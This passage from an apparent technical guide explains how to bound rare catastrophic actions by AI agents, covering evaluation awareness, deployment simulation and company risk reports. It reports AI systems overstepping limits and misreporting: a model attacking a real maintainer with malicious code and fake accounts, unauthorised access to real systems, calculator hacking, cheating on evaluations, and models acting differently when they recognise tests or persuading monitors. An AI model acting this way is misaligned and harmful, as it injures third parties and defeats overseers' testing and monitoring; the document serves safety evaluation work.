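(v/u) × 3/n.

When v equals u, this is the original 3/n. The agent therefore doesn't have to be completely convinced that a test is real, as long as it is no more suspicious of the test than of real work.

An average value of u can still be misleading. Suppose 5% of the test tasks give the agent access to a production database, and the agent recognises all of these as tests but believes every other task is real. Overall u is 0.95, which seems to give a bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. But u is 0 on the only tasks where the agent could delete a database, so the test provides no evidence about deletions. The developer needs to know u for trajectories where the harmful event is possible.

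### When behaviour can't settle the question

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, published in February, gives a formal version of this problem. In the paper's model, an agent chooses its actions based on the history so far and on a signal that is correlated with being in a test, such as a placeholder name. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
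- The agent's behaviour may depend on the signal.
- At least two different hypotheses about the agent predict the same behaviour on every history the test can produce, but different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test on those histories can distinguish the two hypotheses, even if it is repeated. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the agent's actions, averaged over the signal. These probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so every possible record has the same probability under both.

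Santos-Grueiro illustrates the result with agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent follows a safe path when it sees guardrails and takes a risky shortcut when it doesn't. It would pass all 1,000 tests, so the rule of three would put its rate of shortcuts below 0.3%, but it takes the shortcut in about half of the deployment layouts. An agent that has no hidden aim and merely relies on the guardrails to find its way would pass the same tests.

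The theorem depends most on its third assumption, which nearly states the conclusion. Whether the assumption holds for a particular trained agent is an empirical question, and Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional rather than a universal impossibility. To show that such behaviour is possible in a language model, Santos-Grueiro fine-tunes Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt openly signals a test. The fine-tuned model behaves differently when the prompt conveys the same intent only implicitly.

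The theorem also requires the two hypotheses to agree exactly on the test (u = 0). An agent that mistakes even one test in 1,000 for real use would eventually misbehave during a test, although perhaps only after far more trajectories than anyone could run. An agent can also pass tests without recognising them if it misbehaves rarely enough, and *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* shows that models can deliberately act at low frequencies.

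A second result limits how much an agent's behaviour can change between test and deployment. Let I be the information, in nats, that the signal carries about whether the agent is being tested or deployed. If the two are equally likely beforehand, I is 0 for a useless signal and 0.69 for a perfect one, and the probability of any action can differ between test and deployment by at most √(2I). A test that reveals nothing therefore can't change the agent's behaviour. For the bound to be useful for rare events, though, the signal must carry almost no information, because guaranteeing a difference of at most 10⁻⁴ requires I to be below 5 × 10⁻⁹.

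### Replaying real conversations

The obvious way to make a test hard to recognise is to build it from real use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method of this kind called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from conversations that users had with an earlier model, after removing identifying information. The method has five steps:

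1. Pick a user message at random and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use fixed automated graders to measure how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Its main forecasts were about 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the team registered three hypotheses in advance. They improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before any of them had looked at the outcomes.

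The results did not support the first hypothesis, that simulation would forecast better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

The second prediction was that simulation would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had previously caused misbehaviour. Simulation did better on six of the nine behaviours that both methods covered (p = 0.047). But the team found and fixed an error in the competing forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmatory. Before the fix, simulation had done better on eight of the nine (p = 0.006).

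The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the audit found none. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain 20 cases on average and have a 99.5% chance of containing at least ten. The conclusion assumes that the audit finds any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for this assumption is one earlier case, calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The audit would have found that behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

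The first result is less damaging than it sounds because many rates barely changed between the two models, which makes the old rate hard to beat as a forecast. For the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, simulation was closer to the truth than the old rate in eight. The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

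The largest error is more worrying. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a fall when the rate actually rose. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

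Catastrophic actions by agents usually depend on tools too. If a simulated environment understated their rate 21-fold, a test that found none and seemed to limit them to 150 a month would really limit them to only about 3,100. An environment can therefore be realistic enough that the agent doesn't suspect a test and still give the wrong rate.

### How often the model recognised a test

Williams and colleagues measured awareness of being tested in three ways, all using trajectories produced by GPT-5.2. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each trajectory and classified it as real traffic or a test. One monitor checked the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another checked for any reasoning about how somebody might be overseeing or grading it.

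| Source of trajectories | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

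Across all the traditional tests, the classifier correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of trajectories as tests. It mostly relied on obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. False alarms in real traffic came largely from users informally testing the model or seeking help with school assignments.

Suppose a model behaved well exactly when this classifier would output "test". For simulated deployment, v/u would be 0.9462/0.9488, or 0.997, so the 3/n bound would hardly change. For MonorepoBench, u would be only 0.0049, so the bound would rise about 190-fold.

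The comparison favours the simulation in one respect, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that they aren't its own. The classification rates don't measure this effect.

Simulated deployments also can't provide the formal guarantee from Santos-Grueiro's inequality. The gap between 5.38% and 5.12% corresponds to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ nats of information, over 3,000 times the limit for a difference of 10⁻⁴, and a better classifier might extract more. Simulated deployment makes it less plausible that a model treats the test differently, but doesn't rule this out.

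### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step often depends on files, services and network responses that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the result of each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 trajectories from coding agents that OpenAI employees had used.

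The simulator had four aids: the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. Another model judged realism by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same trajectory and trying to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would pick the simulated continuation 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four.

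This is a strong result for ordinary coding work, but catastrophic actions are harder to simulate. The original trajectory helps most when the new agent does roughly what the old one did. If the new agent starts deleting backups and the old one never did, the simulator has to generate what happens next without that guide, and any mistake could alert the agent that it is being tested. The model that looked for differences was also based on GPT-5.4, while the agent in these tests was the newer GPT-5.5. An agent that is better at detecting simulations than the model used to check them could have a lower u than the 49.5% suggests.

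The method can also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues state that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. OpenAI puts the practical limit in these experiments at one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as in importance sampling. They add that this wouldn't be enough for failures that depend on new abilities or tools that old conversations don't involve.

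If a simulation of a million replies contained no catastrophic actions, it would give an upper bound of about three in a million per reply. The bound would apply only to single replies to conversations like last year's, and an agent may need hundreds of steps to do serious damage. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were of common faults such as inventing facts, many of which show up in one reply.

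Outside testers seldom have private conversations to replay. When Williams and colleagues instead used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This is accurate enough to be useful for chat, but they caution that nobody has validated a public substitute for private agent data.

### Which kind of suspicion matters

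The three columns of the awareness table differ so much that the choice of column can determine the result. GPT-5.2 classified every SWE-Bench trajectory as a test when asked, but never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning. The first measure gives u = 0 and therefore no bound, while the second gives u = 1 and the full 3/n bound.

The bound depends on the share of trajectories in which suspicion of a test doesn't stop the harmful action. An agent that is certain it is in a test but would act the same way in deployment therefore counts as taking the test for real. Asking an agent whether it is in a test measures its ability to detect tests, and the question itself may prompt a suspicion that the agent would not otherwise have had. Counting the suspicions an agent writes down can miss some that affect its behaviour and include passing doubts that don't.

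Evidence from models' internal activations also suggests that spoken suspicion is a poor measure of whether a model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters, looking in each for a direction in the activations that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer, this direction ranked a test prompt as more test-like than an ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

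They then compared the internal signal with the models' replies to 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness. The correlation between the internal signal and the written suspicion never exceeded 0.19, and for most models a random direction correlated about as strongly. The internal measure is rough, because benchmark questions differ from ordinary chat in style and subject as well as purpose. Still, a developer who counts only written suspicion could easily overestimate u.

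Evaluators can estimate u more directly, without relying on what the agent says, by measuring a milder behaviour that is common enough to count. Suppose an agent skips a required confirmation in 2% of real trajectories but only 0.5% of test trajectories on similar tasks. If suspicion explains the whole difference, u/v is about a quarter, and the bound for the running example rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻⁴. This method assumes that suspicion suppresses the catastrophic action no more strongly than the mild one, which is doubtful because an agent has more reason to hide the worse behaviour.

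### Making the test more realistic

The UK AI Security Institute tried to raise u by improving the test environment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated research jobs at an AI company, where each had chances to sabotage safety research. They built on Petri, an open-source program in which one language model simulates the users and tool results for another, and reproduced the tools and message formats of Claude Code, a commercial coding agent.

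To measure realism, the researchers took logs of the institute's own work with Claude Code and ran the same tasks through their simulation. When they showed Claude models a real trajectory and a simulated one side by side, the best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. On the sabotage tasks, however, every model they compared could tell the simulation from the real logs. The models' reasoning suggested that this was because the tasks were more sensitive and had higher stakes than anything in the logs.

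Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness caused by an unrealistic environment from awareness caused by the task itself. Better simulation can remove the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable. The second kind needn't invalidate the test if the same tasks would make the agent equally suspicious in deployment, because v would then fall along with u. However, current deployments contain few such tasks, so a developer can't easily check this.

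The evaluation found no sabotage by any of the four models. A model judge flagged a few trajectories, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. In 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Both models also often refused the work, and a refused task gives little opportunity for covert sabotage. The number of trajectories that count towards a bound is therefore smaller than the number of runs, even before any correction for u.

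The procedure could also hide some suspicion. When a model voiced doubts, the simulator could return to an earlier point and try a different approach. Souly and colleagues report results for all branches as well as for the last one, which matters because the last branch tends to contain fewer voiced doubts. Keeping only branches without them would select for models that stay silent, whether or not they have recognised the test.

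### Telling the agent that the target is real

Experimenters can also change what an agent has reason to believe and see whether its actions change. Heidari and colleagues intervened inside four models, pushing their activations towards the test-like side of the direction they had found. This raised the average score for written suspicion by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But they measured only what the models wrote, so the result doesn't show whether harmful actions would have become rarer. Strong pushes also made some models produce empty or broken replies.

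A security incident allowed the UK institute to test actions. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated.

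Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst of these runs in October, with a language model inventing all the tool results. During long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the situation.

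After about four of the edits, which gave Mythos 5 evidence about the target, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 samples.

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the target was simulated, the edits should have reduced the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest instead that it reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for a coding assistant, but a human programmer might have one too. They compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

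Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

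This result is in one way encouraging for estimating rates. An agent whose actions don't depend on whether it thinks the target is real will behave in a simulation much as it would outside, so its failures in tests are good evidence about deployment. The replays don't fully establish that Mythos 5 is such an agent, because they were themselves simulations of a single incident, and it may have privately discounted the added information. But the original attack took place on the real internet, so it is hard to dismiss the behaviour as something that happens only in simulations.

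### Two beliefs with opposite effects

An agent can believe that its targets are simulated without believing that anyone is testing its conduct. The first belief can make harm more likely, because the agent may conclude that nobody will be hurt. The second can make harm less likely, because the agent may conclude that it should behave well. If the agent also causes harm with probability r when it does not take a situation for real, the rate in the test becomes

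uq + (1 − u)r.

A test with no failures still bounds uq, since the added term can't be negative. But when a test does contain failures, they may come from r, so the deployment rate could be lower than the test rate. For example, in a further set of simulated hacking exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in about a third. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such failures as important evidence, which seems right for catastrophic actions, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation during real use.

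The same exercises, with 100 scenarios and eight models, show how the second belief can obscure whether a model has improved. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose correctly 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models recognised the purpose much more often.

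Either better training or a fall in u with no change in q could explain the whole improvement. If Mythos 5 believed nearly every run was real and Mythos 5.1 believed only one in 200 was, the attack rate would drop from 60% to 0.3% even if both models were equally dangerous in deployment. A fall in u that large seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since the newer models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task as their reason for not attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues still conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

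An experiment could separate the two explanations by making the newer models less suspicious of a test without changing the opportunity for harm. If attacks stayed rare as suspicion fell, the improvement would more likely be real. The 16 edits are not such an experiment, because they concerned whether the victim was real, and an agent can believe the victim is real while still suspecting that someone is watching its behavior.

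## Assembling one bound and checking someone else's

In the running example, an agent completes 20,000 test trajectories, 50 on each of 400 tasks, and the judge finds no harmful events. After release, the agent will run a million trajectories a month. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% on its rate of harmful events, or 150 a month. Before using that number in a release decision, the developer has to correct it for harmful events the judge missed, repeated runs of the same tasks, kinds of task missing from the test, and the possibility that the agent recognized it was being tested.

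### The running example, one correction at a time

Suppose that, as in the earlier examples, the judge flagged 27 of 30 known positives, and the agent skipped a required confirmation four times as often in a small internal pilot as in similar tests. Reviewers have also read 1,000 random tasks from the logs of an earlier version and found that 20 were of a kind missing from the test set.

The clean test, the judge's sensitivity and the share of missing tasks all come from samples, so chance can distort each one. The developer allows a 5% chance of error in total and assigns a third of it to each. The limit from the clean test then rises from 3.0/n to 4.1/n, the judge's sensitivity is at least 72%, and at most 3.2% of deployment tasks are of a missing kind.

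The table shows the bound after each step, once with as few assumptions as possible and once with some that a developer might defend. Both versions treat the 400 tasks as a random sample of the kinds of task they cover.

| Step | Fewest assumptions | More assumptions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 0.015% | 0.015% | Measured |
| Split the error three ways | 0.020% | 0.020% | Arithmetic |
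| Judge sensitivity | 0.028% | 0.028% | Measured on known positives, assumed for real events |
| Clustering | 1.4% | 0.45% | Left: one run per task counts. Right: assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.3 |
| Task mix | 4.6% | 0.50% | Missing share measured. Right: assumes missing kinds are at most five times as dangerous |
| Test detection | no bound | 2.0% | Right: fourfold gap measured for skipped confirmations, assumed for the harmful event |
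| Events in a month of a million trajectories | up to 1 million | 20,000 | Planned volume |

The left column allows for an agent that causes harm on every task of a kind missing from the test and recognises every test. The right column assumes that neither happens, so its 95% confidence holds only if those assumptions are correct. Its final figure is still more than 130 times the raw one. No developer could release a dangerous agent on that basis, but the figure mostly reflects a poorly designed test and doesn't show that this agent is dangerous.

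With the same number of trajectories, the developer could instead have run 20,000 different tasks once each, replayed from recent logs. The bound would no longer need a correction for repeated runs, and the missing kinds of task would appear about as often as in real use. If the agent were also no more suspicious of the replays than of real work, the only remaining correction would be for the judge. The bound would then be 0.025%, or 250 events a month, 80 times lower than before. This bound still assumes that the simulated tools behave like the real ones and that the known positives resemble real events.

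### Dividing the 5% error

If each of several bounds is false in at most a share δ_i of repetitions, then at least one of them is false in at most δ_1 + δ_2 + … of repetitions. This rule, the union bound, holds however the errors are related. Splitting a total error share among several bounds raises the limit from a clean test only modestly, because that limit depends on δ_i only through its logarithm. For example, splitting 5% equally among ten bounds gives each 0.5% and raises the limit from 3.0/n to 5.3/n.

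The shares of the 5% needn't be equal. If only the test and the judge need a share, giving each 2.5% produces a bound of 5.0/n, while giving the test 4% and the judge 1% lowers it to 4.6/n. The developer has to choose the split before seeing the results. The 5% doesn't include the chance that an assumption is wrong.

Combining worst cases loosens the bound far more. Suppose a bound is the product of five uncertain factors, and the 95% limit for each is three times its best estimate. Multiplying the limits gives 3⁵, or 243 times the best estimate of the product. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the 95% limit for the product is only about 12 times the best estimate, because errors on that scale combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. But the smaller figure requires a probability distribution for each factor, and for an assumed factor that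 distribution is itself a judgment.

Some worst cases are also unlikely to occur together. The 1.4% in the table assumes that the task alone determines whether harm occurs and that the judge misses over a quarter of events. Under the first assumption, a dangerous task would produce 50 harmful trajectories, and the judge would almost certainly flag at least one unless it made the same mistake every time. A developer who can show that the judge's misses vary from run to run could use 1.0% instead.

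### Comparing the methods

None of the lowest rates in this table comes from a catastrophic action by an agent using tools.

| Method | Access needed | Key assumption | Kind of guarantee | Lowest rate checked against a reference | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Running the agent | Independent trajectories from the deployment mix | Upper confidence bound | Exact in theory, but bounds nothing below about 3/n | Too loose for rare events |
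| Conformal control | A risk score, labels and the power to stop the agent | Calibration and deployment are exchangeable | Limit on harm that passes the gate, usually on average | Targets of about 8% | Misses the target when tasks change |
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities from the target and an altered model | The altered model produces every important kind of failure | Unbiased estimate | About 10⁻⁹ for single tokens, 10⁻⁴ for harmful replies | A precise estimate that omits a kind of failure |
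| Splitting | Copies of the whole environment in mid-run | The progress score recognises every route to failure | Unbiased estimate | About 10⁻⁵ for toxic stories | Drops dangerous runs that look harmless early on |
| Input-space estimation | Usually model internals, plus a sample or formula for inputs | The tail has the assumed shape | Best guess | About 10⁻⁹ for tokens from very small models | Misses a sharply defined trigger |
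| Extrapolation | Failure probabilities for many tasks, or two related models | The trend continues | Forecast | A few in 100,000 for short code | Too low when a new cause appears beyond the data |

Counting works best for rates above about one in 10,000, and the developer should spend the budget on new tasks rather than repeated runs. For rarer events on a task already known to be risky, importance sampling suits a short decision in a model whose token probabilities are available. Splitting suits a long run in a virtual machine if every route to the failure passes through recognisable milestones.

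Conformal gates are most useful against frequent, milder harms, which produce enough failures for calibration. Extrapolation and input-space estimation can help a developer decide which tasks to test next, but neither estimate should decide a release on its own. A counting bound should appear alongside any estimate from the last four rows, because all four methods can miss a kind of failure without the results showing it.

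Outsiders who can only send prompts and read replies are mostly limited to counting and to splitting on prompts.

### Why testing alone runs out

Kaur calculates when a larger clean test, meaning one with no failures, stops being worthwhile. Suppose we want to know whether the failure rate is p or half of p, and we call a result useful if it at least halves the odds of the higher rate. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't do that if p is below 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. With 20,000 trials, the limit is about 7 × 10⁻⁵. For harms too rare for any feasible test to reach, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other evidence.

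Engineers reached a similar conclusion about aircraft and reactor software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A system that just met this limit would fail once every ten billion hours on average, so engineers would have to test one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect one failure.

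They also examined whether testers could save time by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement at ten inputs a second. But the later faults would be so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs in the experiment, the time needed to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

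Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. If two separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, they will both fail together once in 100 million runs only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify that assumption at such low rates. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of two safeguards for an agent also assumes independence, which is especially doubtful if both safeguards use similar models.

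In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood says the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Littlewood and Strigini had argued in 1993 against using testing to demonstrate extreme reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites them alongside IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

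Agents are easier to test than flight software in one respect. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can work for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test, and a developer can similarly shorten testing by running thousands of agents in parallel. Showing a rate below one in 100 million takes about 300 million clean trajectories. At half an hour each, that is 17,000 years of running time, or about 20 months with 10,000 agents at once. Creating 300 million realistic and unrelated tasks would probably be harder than running them.

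### What other evidence can add

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers means, motive and opportunity to assess whether agents inside AI companies could start running without permission. This approach helps with rare events because a developer can often measure means and opportunity without waiting for the agent to misbehave unprompted.

Suppose the backups are on a separate system and the agent has no password for it. Engineers instruct the agent to wipe them anyway, and it fails in all 300 attempts. We can combine this result with the redesigned test, which gave a bound of 250 attempted deletions a month, by splitting the error three ways. The limit on attempts is then about 280 per million trajectories, and at most 1.4% of attempts succeed, so the bound on completed deletions is about four a month.

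The calculation assumes that the agent tries as hard when instructed as it would on its own, and that unprompted attempts don't happen mainly where success is easiest, such as on a server with a password left in a file. Still, 300 instructed attempts lowered the bound on completed deletions more than 60-fold. Achieving the same reduction by counting alone would have taken more than a million additional clean trajectories.

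Evidence about motive is harder to turn into a number. A developer can examine whether training rewarded similar behaviour and how earlier models trained in a similar way behaved. Model internals may also reveal an intention that the agent never writes down. This evidence can change which rates seem plausible before the test, and Bayesian methods are one way to include it.

### A prior stated only in part

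Most experts don't know enough to justify a full prior distribution. An engineer may be willing to say that the rate is probably below one in a million, but have no view about what it would be if it were higher. With conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only that part of the prior and uses the least favourable distribution consistent with it.

Let θ be the prior probability that the rate is at most ε. To find a bound b, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above b. A clean test is less likely at ε than at any lower rate, so it gives the safe possibility as little support as the statement allows. Just above b, a clean test is more likely than at any higher rate, so the dangerous possibility keeps as much support as it can. After n independent clean trajectories, the probability that the rate exceeds b is then at most

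(1 − θ)(1 − b)^n / [(1 − θ)(1 − b)^n + θ(1 − ε)^n].

Setting this to 5% and solving for b gives approximately

b = ε + ln[19(1 − θ)/θ]/n

for θ up to 95%. The table uses ε = 10⁻⁶ and 20,000 independent clean trajectories.

| Prior probability that the rate is at most one in a million | Upper bound after the test |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 95% | 10⁻⁶ |

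An even prior gives almost exactly the rule of three. An engineer who starts at 90% gets a bound four times lower, and a sceptic who starts at 10% gets a higher one. In the last row, the bound comes entirely from the prior and would be the same without the 20,000 trajectories. Anyone presenting such a bound should report θ and the evidence for it, because a small change in θ can change the bound more than the whole test does.

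### Updating after release

Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the agent will never take the catastrophic action, and has no view about its rate in the other 10% of cases. After 20,000 independent clean trajectories, the chance of an event in the first month, with a million trajectories, could still be as high as about 9%. The worst case within that 10% is a rate of around four in a million. An agent with that rate passes the test 92% of the time but has a 98% chance of causing an event during the month.

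If the first month passes without an event, the corresponding limit for the second month falls to 2.6%. Real use is therefore much stronger evidence than the test, but users bear most of the risk while the developer collects that evidence. Releasing to a few users first doesn't change the total chance of an event over the first million trajectories unless the developer learns something during the release. A limited release helps if failures do less damage at a small scale or if warning signs appear before a catastrophe.

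Blocked attempts are the most useful warning sign. If only one attempt in 100 gets past the permissions, the first attempt is harmless 99% of the time, and the developer has a chance to withdraw the agent. This works only if somebody detects the attempt and has already decided how many attempts should stop the release.

In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It was more confident in this because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That is reasonable evidence against frequent, visible disasters, but much weaker evidence against rare or well-hidden ones.

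Incidents can also take months to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests in which the models had internet access. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case in that set, which had occurred in January.

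Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four known cases gives a 95% lower limit of only 47% on the search's sensitivity, and that figure assumes any remaining cases are about as easy to find.

A list of incidents also isn't enough to calculate a rate. METR's catalogue of 44 agent incidents includes 18 from its own capability evaluations, which it chose as the most interesting after a quick review. The same evaluations produced more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. Calculating a rate from the 44 incidents would require knowing how many trajectories everyone searched and how thoroughly.

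These problems are a reason to assess repeatedly rather than once at release. In its June progress report, METR (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than the usual focus on one model at its public release.

### What companies report now

System cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, often report a share of 0%. Reichherzer and colleagues cite the card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a share of 0.0% and no attempts by the model to circumvent an automatic review of its actions. The upper bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 per million, if there were no attempts in 1,000 independent samples, and 30 per million if there were none in 100,000. If a card gives only the rounded percentage, 0.0% could also mean 49 failures in 100,000.

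Anthropic's risk reports instead make a broader argument. The misalignment section of its August 2026 *Risk Report* combines claims about what the models can do covertly, how likely unknown misalignment is, and whether safeguards would prevent harm. Anthropic calls severe misalignment that appears across most situations "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the actual training process and the alignment assessment. Together these are strong evidence only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason, such as a model hiding its aims during both training and testing.

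Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in the previous report to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

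The reviewers agreed that the risk was low as of July 15, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, summarises their reasons. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a high risk if there were one. Anthropic's benchmark for covert abilities was a poor guide to whether a model could evade internal monitoring, because it left out tactics that models later used in real incidents, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate.

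The public version also omitted some evidence, including past examples of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. After seeing these, the reviewers considered the monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested, and two ways of sabotaging safety research riskier. One of their main recommendations was to test the monitoring end to end by having people or models try to defeat it. For a numerical bound, such a test also measures the whole chain of safeguards at once, so nobody has to multiply together worst-case estimates for each part.

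A conclusion that depends on models' limited capabilities stops holding as models improve. In the backup example, a new model that attempted deletions just as often but could always get past the permissions would raise the bound on completed deletions from four a month to 280. The reviewers' agreement about July's models is therefore weak evidence about their successors.

Later reviews may have more information to work with. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff roughly the same internal access as its own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in agreed categories and makes the final decision about what falls into them. METR is allowed to state publicly what access it received.

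### Questions to ask about any reported rate

- What exactly counts as the event, and did the developer settle that before anyone read the trajectories?
- How many trajectories were there, on how many unrelated tasks? Does 0% mean none, or a number that rounds to zero?
- What is the upper bound, at what confidence, and how many earlier versions or test campaigns failed before this one passed?
- How often does the judge catch known cases, where did those cases come from, and did anyone read a random sample of what it left unflagged?
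- Which kinds of real task are missing from the test, and how dangerous would they have to be to change the conclusion?
- Could the agent tell that it was in a test, and is it equally suspicious in real use?
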